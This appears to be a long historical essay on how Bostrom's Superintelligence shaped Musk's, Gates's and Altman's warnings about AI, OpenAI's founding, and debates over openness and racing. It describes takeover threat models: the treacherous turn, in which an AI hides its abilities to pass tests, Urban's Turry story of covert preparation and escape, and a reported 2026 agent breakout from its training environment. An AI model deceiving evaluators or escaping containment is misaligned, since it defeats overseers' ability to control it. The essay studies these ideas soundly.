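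Levy asked whether that would also help a Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together hold the bad ones in check, and he thought many AIs would do the same. He considered this much safer than having one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract that AI if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

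Altman and Musk's decision follows partly from *Superintelligence*. They accepted that superhuman AI was coming and that whoever controlled the first such system might dominate everyone else. OpenAI promised in its launch statement to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). This promise is close to Bostrom's common good principle.

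The founders' strategy, though, went against the book's advice. Bostrom wanted less racing, but they joined the race to beat its leader. They also offered a multipolar world as protection, although Bostrom saw serious dangers in one. Altman's remedy for an AI that "goes off the rails" was other AIs. That helps only if people can control those other AIs, and Bostrom's main worry is that nobody may be able to control any of them.

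The plan also had two aims that were hard to reconcile. Altman told Musk he wanted to build the first general AI, but both men told Levy they wanted many AIs. Being first matters most in a fast takeoff, which is also when no other AI would be strong enough to keep the first one in check. The two aims are therefore compatible only if whoever builds the first AI gives away their lead when it matters most.

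### Alexander's objection and a private reply

Alexander thought openness could be disastrous. He imagined people in the 1920s so afraid of one country monopolising the atomic bomb that they invent a version anyone can build from car parts, and post the instructions to every household. This version tends to blow up half the world if the builder makes a mistake.

Alexander then replaced Dr. Evil with Dr. Amoral, who is in a hurry and does not worry about control. His rival, Dr. Good, will test an AI until confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests saves time. The hope was that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give that team a large lead. Alexander thought openness would instead let the most careless person in the world decide how soon an AI is switched on, because if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the work and run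 it while Dr. Good is still testing.

He conceded that OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he expected neither. He illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. An AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, but it took nearly eleven years, during which several companies produced steadily better systems. So far, events have been closer to the slow case. They are weaker evidence about how easy AI is to control, or how quickly it will improve once it does most of the research.

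Alexander's weakest passage is about monopoly. He expected governments to break up any company that grew too powerful, and thought that even Larry Page ruling the world would be a much smaller disaster than extinction. That comparison may be right, but, as he went on to acknowledge, a company with a fast enough AI could act before a government could stop it. He was puzzled that people who had read Bostrom were behind OpenAI, and suspected it was an "act of desperation" by people who saw careless teams getting ahead.

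The founders answered Alexander only among themselves. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

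Sutskever had in effect accepted Alexander's argument for the period when it would matter most. But three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that the group would make everything it developed available to everyone, and that this would keep people safe.

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom took up the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He had circulated the paper by August 2016, when Krakovna listed it with Alexander's post in *Clopen AI* (2016) as part of a debate that divided AI safety researchers as well as outsiders. She wrote that many of them were justifiably afraid of a few people having the power to create general AI and choose its values.

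In the near term Bostrom favours almost any kind of openness, because it spreads useful technology. He worries about the final stage of development. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading projects will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. The leading project could not then pause for safety work, or accept a safe system that ran, say, a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, without losing the lead to somebody less careful.

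Bostrom quotes Musk's argument that the best defence against the misuse of AI is to give it to as many people as possible, and agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future. But he doubts that openness would help humans control AI. Many AIs might all escape human control, and competition among humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Laboratories that copied one another's code might also produce AIs with the same flaw. If a balance of power among AIs did help, he suggests, a single developer could build several AIs and would be better placed to keep them equal.

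He also considers a plan much like Sutskever's, in which a project starts open and closes later. This plan avoids most of the danger, since research published early would have spread anyway. But if the project can withdraw its promise to share, that promise doesn't guarantee against monopoly, and such a guarantee had been one of the main reasons for openness.

Bostrom concludes, tentatively, that sharing source code and science late in the race would probably increase existential risk. He recommends openness about safety methods, goals and plans instead. (He thanks all three founders of DeepMind for comments or discussion, along with many others. They were OpenAI's chief competitors, but the argument has to stand or fall on its own.)

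### The case for a careful builder

The founders' better argument was that if somebody is going to build superhuman AI whatever anyone does, it is better for a careful group to get there first, and people who stay out of the race have no say in the outcome. This argument doesn't depend on openness. Musk used it again in July 2023 when he launched another AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that the choice was to "either be a spectator or a participant", and that he did not want a "unipolar world where one company dominates in AI".

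Whether the argument works depends on how the newcomer affects its rivals. Suppose that a single leading laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a more careful rival, with a 10 per cent chance, enters and has even odds of winning, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both of them hurry, so that the newcomer's risk rises to 20 per cent and the older laboratory's to 30, the overall risk becomes 25 per cent, higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. In his 2015 emails, Altman argued that a newcomer could reduce the risk but did not discuss whether competition could increase it.

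Anyone who trusts their own judgement more than their rivals' can use the same argument. Altman and Musk used it against Google, and Musk later used it against OpenAI. Each new company was supposed to make the field safer but also gave the others a reason to hurry. Still, it is hard to show that staying out would have been better. Google had the money, the staff and DeepMind, and Altman may have been right that nobody could have stopped the technology.

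### Asking for limits in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. Altman wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Musk posted, "Dario is right" (Prior, 2026, *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that Altman accepted that putting more effort into safety would have downsides but thought it would be worth it.

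Altman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), where he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

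The thresholds resemble the checkpoints in Altman's 2015 essay. In Bostrom's terms they are a form of capability control, which he considers useful mainly for buying time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. The score is easy to compare between models, but it can't show whether a model is only pretending to cooperate. Altman and Brockman partly allowed for this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

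Altman and Brockman also made Bostrom's argument about races. In September OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of its closed training environment, a pause the company said came "at a real competitive cost". It wanted shared rules so that careful laboratories would not fall behind. Bostrom had described this predicament in his paper on openness, although OpenAI did manage to pause. Yet Altman and Brockman kept part of their original case, writing that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". In a separate statement of its principles, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further.

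Musk's position is less clear. Less than three weeks before he endorsed Amodei's call, he was still arguing that his company had to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not follow his reasoning. SpaceX now does Musk's AI work, which has not gone as he hoped. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), he renamed the engineers' chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". SpaceX rents computers to Google, among others, although Musk had helped found OpenAI to stop Google.

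## Was the book the main source for technology leaders?

On the day of Gates's Reddit session, a *Forbes* writer wrote that *Superintelligence* seemed to be the main foundation for the recent concern about AI. A simple test is to check whom the worried people named when they spoke. The table covers the best-known public statements from May 2014, two months before the book came out, to December 2015, when Altman and Musk launched OpenAI.

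| Date | Who and where | Source named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking and three co-authors, *The Independent* | Other people: I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge |
| 17 June 2014 | Musk, CNBC | None (he cited a film) |
| 2 August 2014 | Musk, Twitter | The book (and Barrat's within two days) |
| 6 October 2014 | Musk, *Vanity Fair* conference | None |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk, MIT | None |
| December 2014 | Hawking, BBC | None |
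| January 2015 | Open letter on AI research | None |
| 21 January 2015 | Gates, interview with Levy | Other people: Musk and Bill Joy |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates, Reddit | Another person: Musk |
| Early 2015 | Altman, blog | The book |
| 29 March 2015 | Gates, Boao Forum | The book |
| Summer 2015 | Open letter against autonomous weapons | None |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's launch statement | None |

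Three of the thirteen statements mention the book, three mention other people, and seven give no source. Two of the thirteen came before the book went on sale, so it appears in three of the remaining eleven.

A speaker's failure to mention the book proves little, since few people give references when they answer a question on a stage. Musk had recommended it only two months before the *Vanity Fair* conference and may well have had it in mind. But the count is also biased in the book's favour, because Musk, Gates and Altman were included in the table partly for recommending it. The order in which Gates named people is more informative. He mentioned Musk to Levy, and again on Reddit, two months before he mentioned Bostrom.

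Altman is the best case for the *Forbes* writer's view, because he praised the book in the essay where he set out his fears. But he called it the best thing he had seen on the topic, so he had evidently seen others, and one of the people who read drafts of the essay ran Yudkowsky's institute.

### Hawking's article

Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge cosmologist, wrote the first of these statements with Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell. Wilczek is a Nobel-winning physicist, and Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. They tied the statement to the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. They argued in *Stephen Hawking*, published in The Independent, that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. A slightly different version was circulating by 22 April, when Wei quoted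 it in *We should take Skynet seriously* on his blog.

The four scientists argue that no physical law prevents anyone from arranging particles so that they compute better than those in a human brain. They cite Good's argument about machines that improve their own design. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. In the short term, they write, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They compare the situation to a message from a superior alien civilisation that expects to arrive in a few decades. They thought people were treating AI more or less as nobody would treat the aliens, by answering, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on".

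Anyone who read this article had seen much of Bostrom's conclusion before his book was published, but the article leaves out the part about goals. Hawking and his co-authors suggest that people might be unable to control a superintelligent machine, but they don't explain why an uncontrolled machine would do harm. Bostrom's explanation rests on orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Musk's remark in October about a harmful "utility function" and Gates's remark to Levy about conflicting goals both contain some of this argument, so neither man can have got all his ideas from Hawking. They could still have got the part about goals from Barrat, or from people who knew Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's work.

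Hawking's group did not mention Bostrom, but they listed his institute, FHI, as one of four non-profit organisations doing serious research on the subject. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted on 6 May that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all advisers to its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Bostrom was on the same board by August at the latest. The article and the book therefore came out of one small circle, so their agreement supports the argument less than it would if strangers had reached it separately.

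Later accounts sometimes treat warnings that came before the book as responses to it. Khatchadourian wrote in November 2015 that physicists such as Hawking had "echoed" the book's warning. Hawking did speak to the BBC after the book came out, but he had already made the same point in the spring of 2014, before it was published.

### Tim Urban's essay

Many people met Bostrom's arguments on Tim Urban's blog, Wait But Why. On 22 January 2015, Urban published the first half of a long essay, *The AI Revolution*, which explains why machines might match people sooner than most readers expect (Urban, 2015). The second half, published at the end of that month, is about what would happen after that (Wait But Why, 2015).

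Urban opens the second half with a quotation from Bostrom and puts *Superintelligence* first in his list of further reading, as the most rigorous and thorough look at the dangers. He recommends Barrat's book for a general overview and for fun. He cites Bostrom's book six times in his notes and Barrat's three times. He borrows Bostrom's fable of the sparrows and the owl, his speeds of takeoff and his list of a superintelligence's powers. He also uses Bostrom's distinction between an oracle that answers questions, a genie that carries out one command at a time and a sovereign that pursues a broad goal by itself. He relies too on a survey of AI experts that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller.

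His main addition is a story about Turry, a robotic arm that practises writing "We love our customers" on cards. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, and to keep improving. The engineers break a rule against connecting such a system to the internet and connect it for an hour, because they are afraid of falling behind competitors. A month later everyone on Earth suffocates within a day. Turry then covers the planet with stacks of cards a mile high and sends out probes to make more elsewhere.

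This story retells Bostrom's paperclip factory example with pens, and Urban labels its stages with Bostrom's terms. Turry's pretence of stupidity is "covert preparation", its hour online is the "escape", and its release of poison gas is the "strike". Urban insists that Turry did not turn evil, because its goal never changed. The essay covered orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which Hawking's article did not.

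Luke Muehlhauser, who had been running Yudkowsky's institute, took Urban's essay seriously enough to correct it in detail. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) wrote that its two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book of a decade earlier. Y Combinator (2018) reported that people had read Urban's posts on AI, Musk and the search for alien life "millions of times", a figure that covers all three subjects together. Knowledge at Wharton counts Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans.

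The dates show that the essay could not have been the origin of Musk's or Gates's concern. Urban quotes Musk on the demon, Hawking on the end of the human race and Gates's answer on Reddit, and asks why such people are so worried. Urban himself had thought films about evil robots unrealistic and was highly skeptical of the danger, but "kept hearing really smart people talking about it". So the warnings helped draw Urban to the subject, and he then sent his readers to Bostrom.

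Urban may have influenced the people who later worked for these leaders. He told Y Combinator that after a talk at a university like MIT, two students told him his posts had decided their careers. One was going to SpaceX and the other into AI. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the book's arguments could reach the industry through employees who read Urban's posts, as well as through executives who read the book.

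### Puerto Rico

The leaders also heard the arguments in person. Tegmark and several others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce large risks from new technology, and it held its first big meeting on AI in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme is in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had helped set up CSER, contributed money. The organisers admitted no journalists, and attendees needed permission to repeat what anyone had said.

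Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks at a three-hour session on the Sunday afternoon called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The panel included Vinge, Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind. Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky and Vinge on the subject in the 1990s, was also at the meeting. The programme left more than two hours free on both Saturday and Sunday for conversation on the beach. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who helped to found OpenAI that December, could directly question almost anyone who had shaped the argument.

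It is hard to say how much of this was due to the book. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) mention it as Bostrom's latest work, but he had directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for nine years and would probably have been invited without it. He was not on the scientific organising committee, although FHI says it organised the meeting and wrote its technical agenda with the Future of Life Institute.

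The committee included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 Asilomar panel, which included neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky. Six years later, the two chairmen helped organise a meeting where Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke, along with the president of the AAAI and researchers from Google. The book may have made this easier, but Horvitz and Selman had been interested in the question long before it was published.

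An open letter followed the meeting, accompanied by a list of research priorities from the meeting. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the director of CSER, described the signatories as AI leaders in academia and industry, together with experts in law, economics and risk. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that they called for the "robust and beneficial development" of AI. Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and Russell all signed. Since the letter was a request for research, someone who thought extinction very unlikely could also sign it.

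Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research in the same month. Conn (2015) writes in *From The New Yorker* that the meeting helped to launch the programme he funded, and that Bostrom was one of the institute's scientific advisers. FHI later received $1.5 million from the programme. By then Musk was supporting Bostrom's work as well as recommending it, so the grant is better evidence of how Musk's concern helped Bostrom than of where that concern came from.

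### The "expanding experts"

Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, thinks the famous names were the problem. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) uses the term "expanding experts" for people with undoubted expertise in one field who pronounce on another. Hawking knew a great deal about black holes, and Musk about making rockets and running companies. Galanos asks why the press and governments listened to them about AI.

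Galanos assembled a chronology of warnings about AI as an existential threat from 2014 to 2018, examined how the commentators' statements in the press affected one another, and then traced those statements into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The approach comes from expert studies, a branch of sociology that examines who is regarded as knowledgeable. Galanos concludes that the warnings systematically shaped the view of AI as a threat and influenced the policy documents, while AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Galanos therefore recommends that governments involve AI experts and that sociologists study the networks connecting the commentators with the new institutes for studying risk.

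A separate search of British newspapers by Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, gives a similar picture of those years. In about 200 articles that mentioned both AI and existential risk, Musk's name appeared more often from 2015 onwards, next to Bostrom's and Martin Rees's. In the summer of 2015 the papers covered a letter in which Hawking and more than a thousand scientists asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2017 Musk called AI a "fundamental existential risk" to civilisation and joined 115 other specialists in another appeal about weapons. Nerlich also found that English-language coverage began to rise sharply only around 2017, and suspects that advances in machine learning and growing ethical worries caused this. If one book had been driving the coverage, the rise should have come sooner.

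Galanos's evidence shows the order of events better than it shows their causes. If a politician quotes Musk in a report, Musk clearly had some influence on the wording, but it's much harder to show that the government would have acted differently without him. Driverless cars, weapons and the fear of unemployment gave governments plenty of other reasons to write about AI in those years.

### Did famous people lend authority they did not have?

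In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos says more bluntly that Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with "little to no AI programming knowledge". Several people in the field agreed that outsiders were causing the alarm. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher, quoted anonymously by Khatchadourian, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier of Microsoft refused to call it a debate because he thought people were using technology to express religious feelings about death.

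The way newspapers presented the warnings supports part of this criticism. Four people wrote the May 2014 article, and Russell was the one with a career in AI, but the headline named only Hawking. Readers could easily have thought that Hawking, a cosmologist, had discovered the danger by himself.

Russell's part in it is also evidence against Galanos's view. He wrote the article with Hawking, helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting and signed the letter. Nine of the eleven members of the organising committee worked in AI, including all three founders of DeepMind and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Experts were among the people who thought the question deserved study, even if they were missing from the newspapers and policy documents.

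Galanos might answer that "expert" should not mean directors and professors here. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos 2023), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with 25 specialists in Britain, uses "specialists" to mean the people who do the everyday technical work of coding and adjusting systems. Some of them told Galanos that hype could harm their research by making people hope for or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating a little to get grants. So the specialists had interests that could lead them to play down the dangers or play up the promise.

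The researchers' signatures, and their attendance at the Puerto Rico meeting, show that the subject had become respectable, but they don't show how many of the researchers accepted Bostrom's argument that catastrophe is the default. Horvitz helped to organise the meeting and wanted research on the danger, but he expected people to avoid it. Within the month, the BBC quoted his view that people would not lose control of AI.

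Programming knowledge also matters more for some parts of the argument than others. Somebody who builds AI systems can judge better than Hawking how soon a machine might reach the human level. But whether a very intelligent machine could have a stupid goal is partly a philosophical question, and Bostrom is not an engineer either. A critic who shows that Musk can't judge the pace of research has found a good reason to ignore Musk's dates, but has not yet answered Omohundro's argument about the chess robot.

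The criticism that people who warn about AI are outsiders has become harder to make since 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent his career on neural networks, left Google and warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. His warning does not show that Musk understood the subject in 2014.

### A source, and then the reference

*Superintelligence* was one of several sources for Musk, Gates and Altman, and Musk's own warnings were another. The *Forbes* writer was wrong about Musk, who was worried before the book came out and had heard about the danger from Hassabis. The writer's claim is closer to the truth for Gates, who said in 2023 that the book had shaped his thinking, though in January 2015 he named Musk instead. The claim may be right about Altman.

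Progress in AI probably influenced when technology leaders took up these arguments more than any one source did. An article republished by Pressenza attributes the sudden headlines about AI risk to systems reaching milestones that, only five years earlier, experts had thought were decades away. It is hard to imagine Musk or Gates recommending the same book if Bostrom had published it in 2004.

Once the leaders had spoken, writers who wanted to explain the leaders' fears needed something to cite. Hawking's article was too short to explain much, and the talks in Puerto Rico were private. Bostrom's book laid out the arguments at length and in order, and Oxford University Press had published it. The *Forbes* writer referred readers to it on the day Gates answered beastcoin, and Urban did the same within days. Shermer, in *Apocalypse A.I*, quoted Musk, Hawking and Gates but used a 2008 paper by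 Yudkowsky to explain how the catastrophe might happen. Still, enough writers cited Bostrom's book that it looked like the origin of fears that Musk and Hawking had held before it came out.

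## Which arguments survived, and which were simplified or lost?

Sam Altman kept more of Bostrom's argument than Musk or Gates did, partly because he wrote a whole essay. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, written in early 2015, he said that a superhuman machine did not have to be the "inherently evil sci-fi version" to kill everyone. It was more likely not to care about people and to wipe them out while doing something else. He compared this to people washing their hands, "not because we actively wish ill towards the bacteria and viruses on them" but to keep the microbes from getting in the way.

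Bostrom makes the same point with an AI that calculates pi and has nothing against people, but has a use for their atoms. Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft of Altman's essay, had also made this point in December 2014. In his World Economic Forum article, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he quoted Yudkowsky's remark that an AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

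Altman's hand-washing comparison covers only part of this. People wash their hands because germs can hurt them, so the comparison best fits an AI that removes people because they might switch it off. An AI that displaces people only to use their land and energy is more like a builder clearing a field. Altman mentioned that case in parentheses, writing that most goals "could make use of resources currently being used by humans". He also thought survival would be a useful subgoal for many kinds of program. He therefore conveyed the basic idea of instrumental convergence but left out Bostrom's exceptions.

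Altman mixed Bostrom's argument with a different one, about evolution. If humans are no longer the fittest species, he wrote, they may disappear, and in a sense this would be "the system working as designed". Bostrom's argument requires only one machine that plans ahead, not natural selection. Altman also suggested that intelligent machines might explain why astronomers see no aliens, since each civilisation could build machines that destroy it and then hide. This fits badly with his point about resources, because a machine that gathered as much matter and energy as it could would be hard to miss.

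Gates kept the point about resources in his interview with Steven Levy, describing a strong AI that controlled them and had goals that conflicted with human ones. In a later interview with Axios, Musk used another of Bostrom's comparisons, likening humanity's prospects to those of gorillas and other primates. The fate of gorillas now depends on people, even though people have not set out to exterminate them.

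### Spam and strawberries

Musk's best-known examples are about goals that go wrong. In a conversation with Walter Isaacson at the *Vanity Fair* conference in October 2014, he imagined a self-improving program assigned to get rid of spam that "determines the best way of getting rid of spam is getting rid of humans". The audience laughed, according to IBTimes UK. Geier explained to *Fortune* readers that humans are where spam comes from.

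The spam example is sound but limited. If people send a billion spam messages a day, a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of them still lets a million through. If nobody is left to send spam, none gets through. The second outcome better meets the goal of a machine designed only to minimize spam. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, and his examples involve smiles and happiness instead of email.

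Most people who hear Musk's story will want to tell the filter not to kill anyone, or will object that such a clever machine would know what its makers meant. Bostrom answers both objections, which makes his version harder to rebut. Because Musk answered neither, the danger in his story looks like an oversight that a competent programmer would fix.

Musk's story also leaves out how a spam filter could gain the power to kill people. John Danaher, a philosopher who summarised the book for IEET, a futurist institute, stresses that Bostrom expects many failures to be harmless. A small mistake in the goal becomes fatal only if the machine already has far more power than everyone else. Musk mentioned self-improvement, which is how the machine would gain that power, but his joke doesn't depend on it.

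In 2016 Musk gave a better example in a clip from Werner Herzog's film *Lo and Behold*, reported in *Fortune* (Hackett, 2016). He said the biggest risk was that people would give AI a badly chosen objective, not that it would develop a will of its own. A fund might tell an AI to increase the value of its investments, and the AI might buy shares in arms companies and start a war. Nobody in this example is malicious, and real firms have the same goal as the fund.

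Musk gave the strawberry example the next year, in an interview with Maureen Dowd for *Vanity Fair*. People often repeat it in words that are not his. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang retold it in a December 2017 BuzzFeed essay, excerpted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022). In Chiang's telling, an AI assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself to do the job better. It might then decide that it could pick the most by destroying civilization and turning the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. The technology publisher O'Reilly prints the same sentences but credits them to the columnist Matt Levine, and calls the example Musk's version of Bostrom's paperclips.

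The strawberries illustrate a different danger from the spam filter. The filter satisfies its instruction in a way nobody wanted, whereas the strawberry picker does roughly what its owners asked but on a ruinous scale, which Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion. A quota would not solve this problem, as Bostrom shows with the example of an AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips. A listener could suppose otherwise from Musk's version, because Musk's AI has the goal of picking as many strawberries as possible.

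### How fast, and how soon

Bostrom's claim about speed concerns what happens after a machine reaches human level. He did not predict that machines would reach that level soon, and he thought the experts he surveyed had, if anything, put too little weight on later dates.

Musk turned Bostrom's conditional argument about self-improving machines into a claim about the present. "I don't think anyone realizes how quickly artificial intelligence is advancing," he told Isaacson, before adding that he was thinking particularly of machines that improve themselves. Few listeners would notice that qualification. In 2014, critics could fairly object to Musk's claim by pointing out that robots still struggled with doors, but this wouldn't have contradicted Bostrom's argument.

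On Reddit, Gates mentioned only the wait of a few decades before machine intelligence became a concern. He did not describe a sudden jump in that intelligence until the Boao Forum two months later. Bostrom's view included both ideas, so someone would have had to follow both occasions to get it.

Altman came closest to Bostrom's account of takeoff speed. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", but allowed that it could be so gradual that people would barely perceive it. Bostrom found a slow takeoff reassuring because governments would have time to act, whereas Altman's slow case is also alarming because people might barely notice it. Altman also described progress in machine intelligence as a "double exponential function", a stronger claim than Bostrom's argument needed. A few months earlier, Muehlhauser had written that neither he nor Bostrom thought AI capabilities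 improved exponentially in general.

### What the leaders left out

None of the three defended the orthogonality thesis. Musk spoke of a harmful utility function, Gates of conflicting goals and Altman of "some other goal", and all of them assumed that a highly intelligent machine could have such a goal. Many people doubt this because they expect a mind far wiser than ours to see that covering the planet with strawberries is pointless. Bostrom addresses that doubt in part of a chapter, but a reader who knew only the leaders' warnings would not have learned that anyone had considered it.

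The leaders said little about why good goals are hard to specify. Musk's film clip is about a poorly chosen objective, and Altman recalled from his time in Stanford's AI lab that programs often succeed in unexpected ways. But Altman then asked governments to require a rule against harming humanity, as though such a rule were easy to write. Bostrom thinks writing one is so hard that he considers having the AI work out what people value instead.

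Bostrom's list of control methods also mostly disappeared. Musk's man with the holy water is relying on confinement, and some of Altman's proposals to governments were capability controls, but neither man explained why Bostrom expected such measures to fail in the end. The treacherous turn is missing from all three men's best-known statements of 2014 and 2015. This matters for Altman's plan to have companies show regulators what their systems could do, because a machine hiding its abilities would pass.

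Whole brain emulation, which Bostrom treats as a serious route to superintelligence, did not interest the leaders. Musk was interested in brain implants, but as a remedy for AI risk. Axios ran its interview with him under the headline "Humans must merge with machines", and Altman had raised the possibility of merging in 2015. The leaders also said nothing about what Bostrom calls mind crime, where a superintelligence trying to understand psychology might simulate people in enough detail for them to suffer, then delete them.

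Bostrom's hopes for superintelligence were also lost. He expects that success in controlling AI would lead to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". The endowment is all the matter and energy that people might one day reach. He calculates that if one teardrop stood for the happiness of a whole life, the happiness of future lives could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Musk, Gates and Altman all spoke hopefully about AI on other occasions. But Gates hoped for hospital robots and Altman for individual empowerment, which are much smaller hopes, and neither man presented them as the reason for taking so much care, as Bostrom does with his. People who knew the book only from Musk's posts could easily have thought that Bostrom wanted no superintelligence at all.

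### The demon and the bomb

Musk's comparison of AI to a summoned demon is absent from Bostrom's argument and conflicts with it. Bostrom's machine gets its goal from the people who build it, whereas a demon already has its own wishes before anyone summons it.

Musk's phrase "more dangerous than nukes" is closer to the source. Near the end of *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Khatchadourian quotes, Bostrom compares humanity to "small children playing with a bomb" and hearing it tick. Khatchadourian also summarises the book as arguing that the danger might exceed that of nuclear weapons. The comparison was therefore already in the book, but Musk changed its point. Bostrom was describing the immaturity of the people holding the bomb, while Musk's post ranks one weapon above another. Musk came nearer to Bostrom's meaning in March 2015, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk quotes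 him warning of something like a nuclear meltdown, which is an accident in a technology built for a useful purpose.

| Argument or image | Bostrom's version | The leaders' version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without malice | An AI calculating pi has a use for human atoms | Altman's hand-washing | Kept |
| Resources help with most goals | Five shared subgoals, with exceptions | Altman's bracket; Gates to Levy | Kept, without the exceptions |
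| Perverse instantiation | Each repair to the goal fails in turn | Musk's spam filter and investment fund | Simplified |
| Infrastructure profusion | Even a limited goal can consume the world | Musk's strawberries | Simplified |
| Takeoff | Possibly fast, but only after human level | Musk: AI is advancing quickly. Gates: a concern in a few decades | Simplified, least by Altman |
| Orthogonality | A thesis he defends | Something everyone assumes | Dropped as a premise |
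| Difficulty of specifying values | A central problem | Musk's film clip, briefly | Mostly dropped |
| Treacherous turn | Good behavior in tests proves little | Absent | Dropped |
| Control methods | Two families, with the weaknesses of each | Holy water; Altman's checkpoints | Mostly dropped |
| Brain emulation | A second main route | Absent | Dropped |
| A good outcome | The reason to take care | Separate, smaller hopes | Dropped from the argument |
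| Nuclear weapons | Children with a bomb | "More dangerous than nukes" | Kept, with a different point |
| The demon | Absent | Musk at MIT | Added |
| Job losses as the first stage | Not part of the case for catastrophe | Gates on Reddit | Added |

### Replies to the slogans

AI researchers mostly replied to the leaders. In 2015 a reporter asked Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to Baidu, about Musk's and Hawking's fears. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports that Ng didn't see "any path for the software we write to turn evil". He said he didn't work on preventing that for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, where people might be dying of pollution in hundreds of years but nobody could usefully do anything about it yet.

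The objection that software will not turn evil responds to Musk's talk of a demon, but Bostrom could accept it and still expect the catastrophe. The joke about Mars does apply to the book, since Bostrom claims that useful research on control can start before the machines exist. Muehlhauser answered that the research would probably take several decades, so it made sense to begin even if the danger was further off than most AI scientists thought. He compared it to climate change. He also conceded that the problem might be easier than it looked, or that governments might deal with it as they had dealt with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

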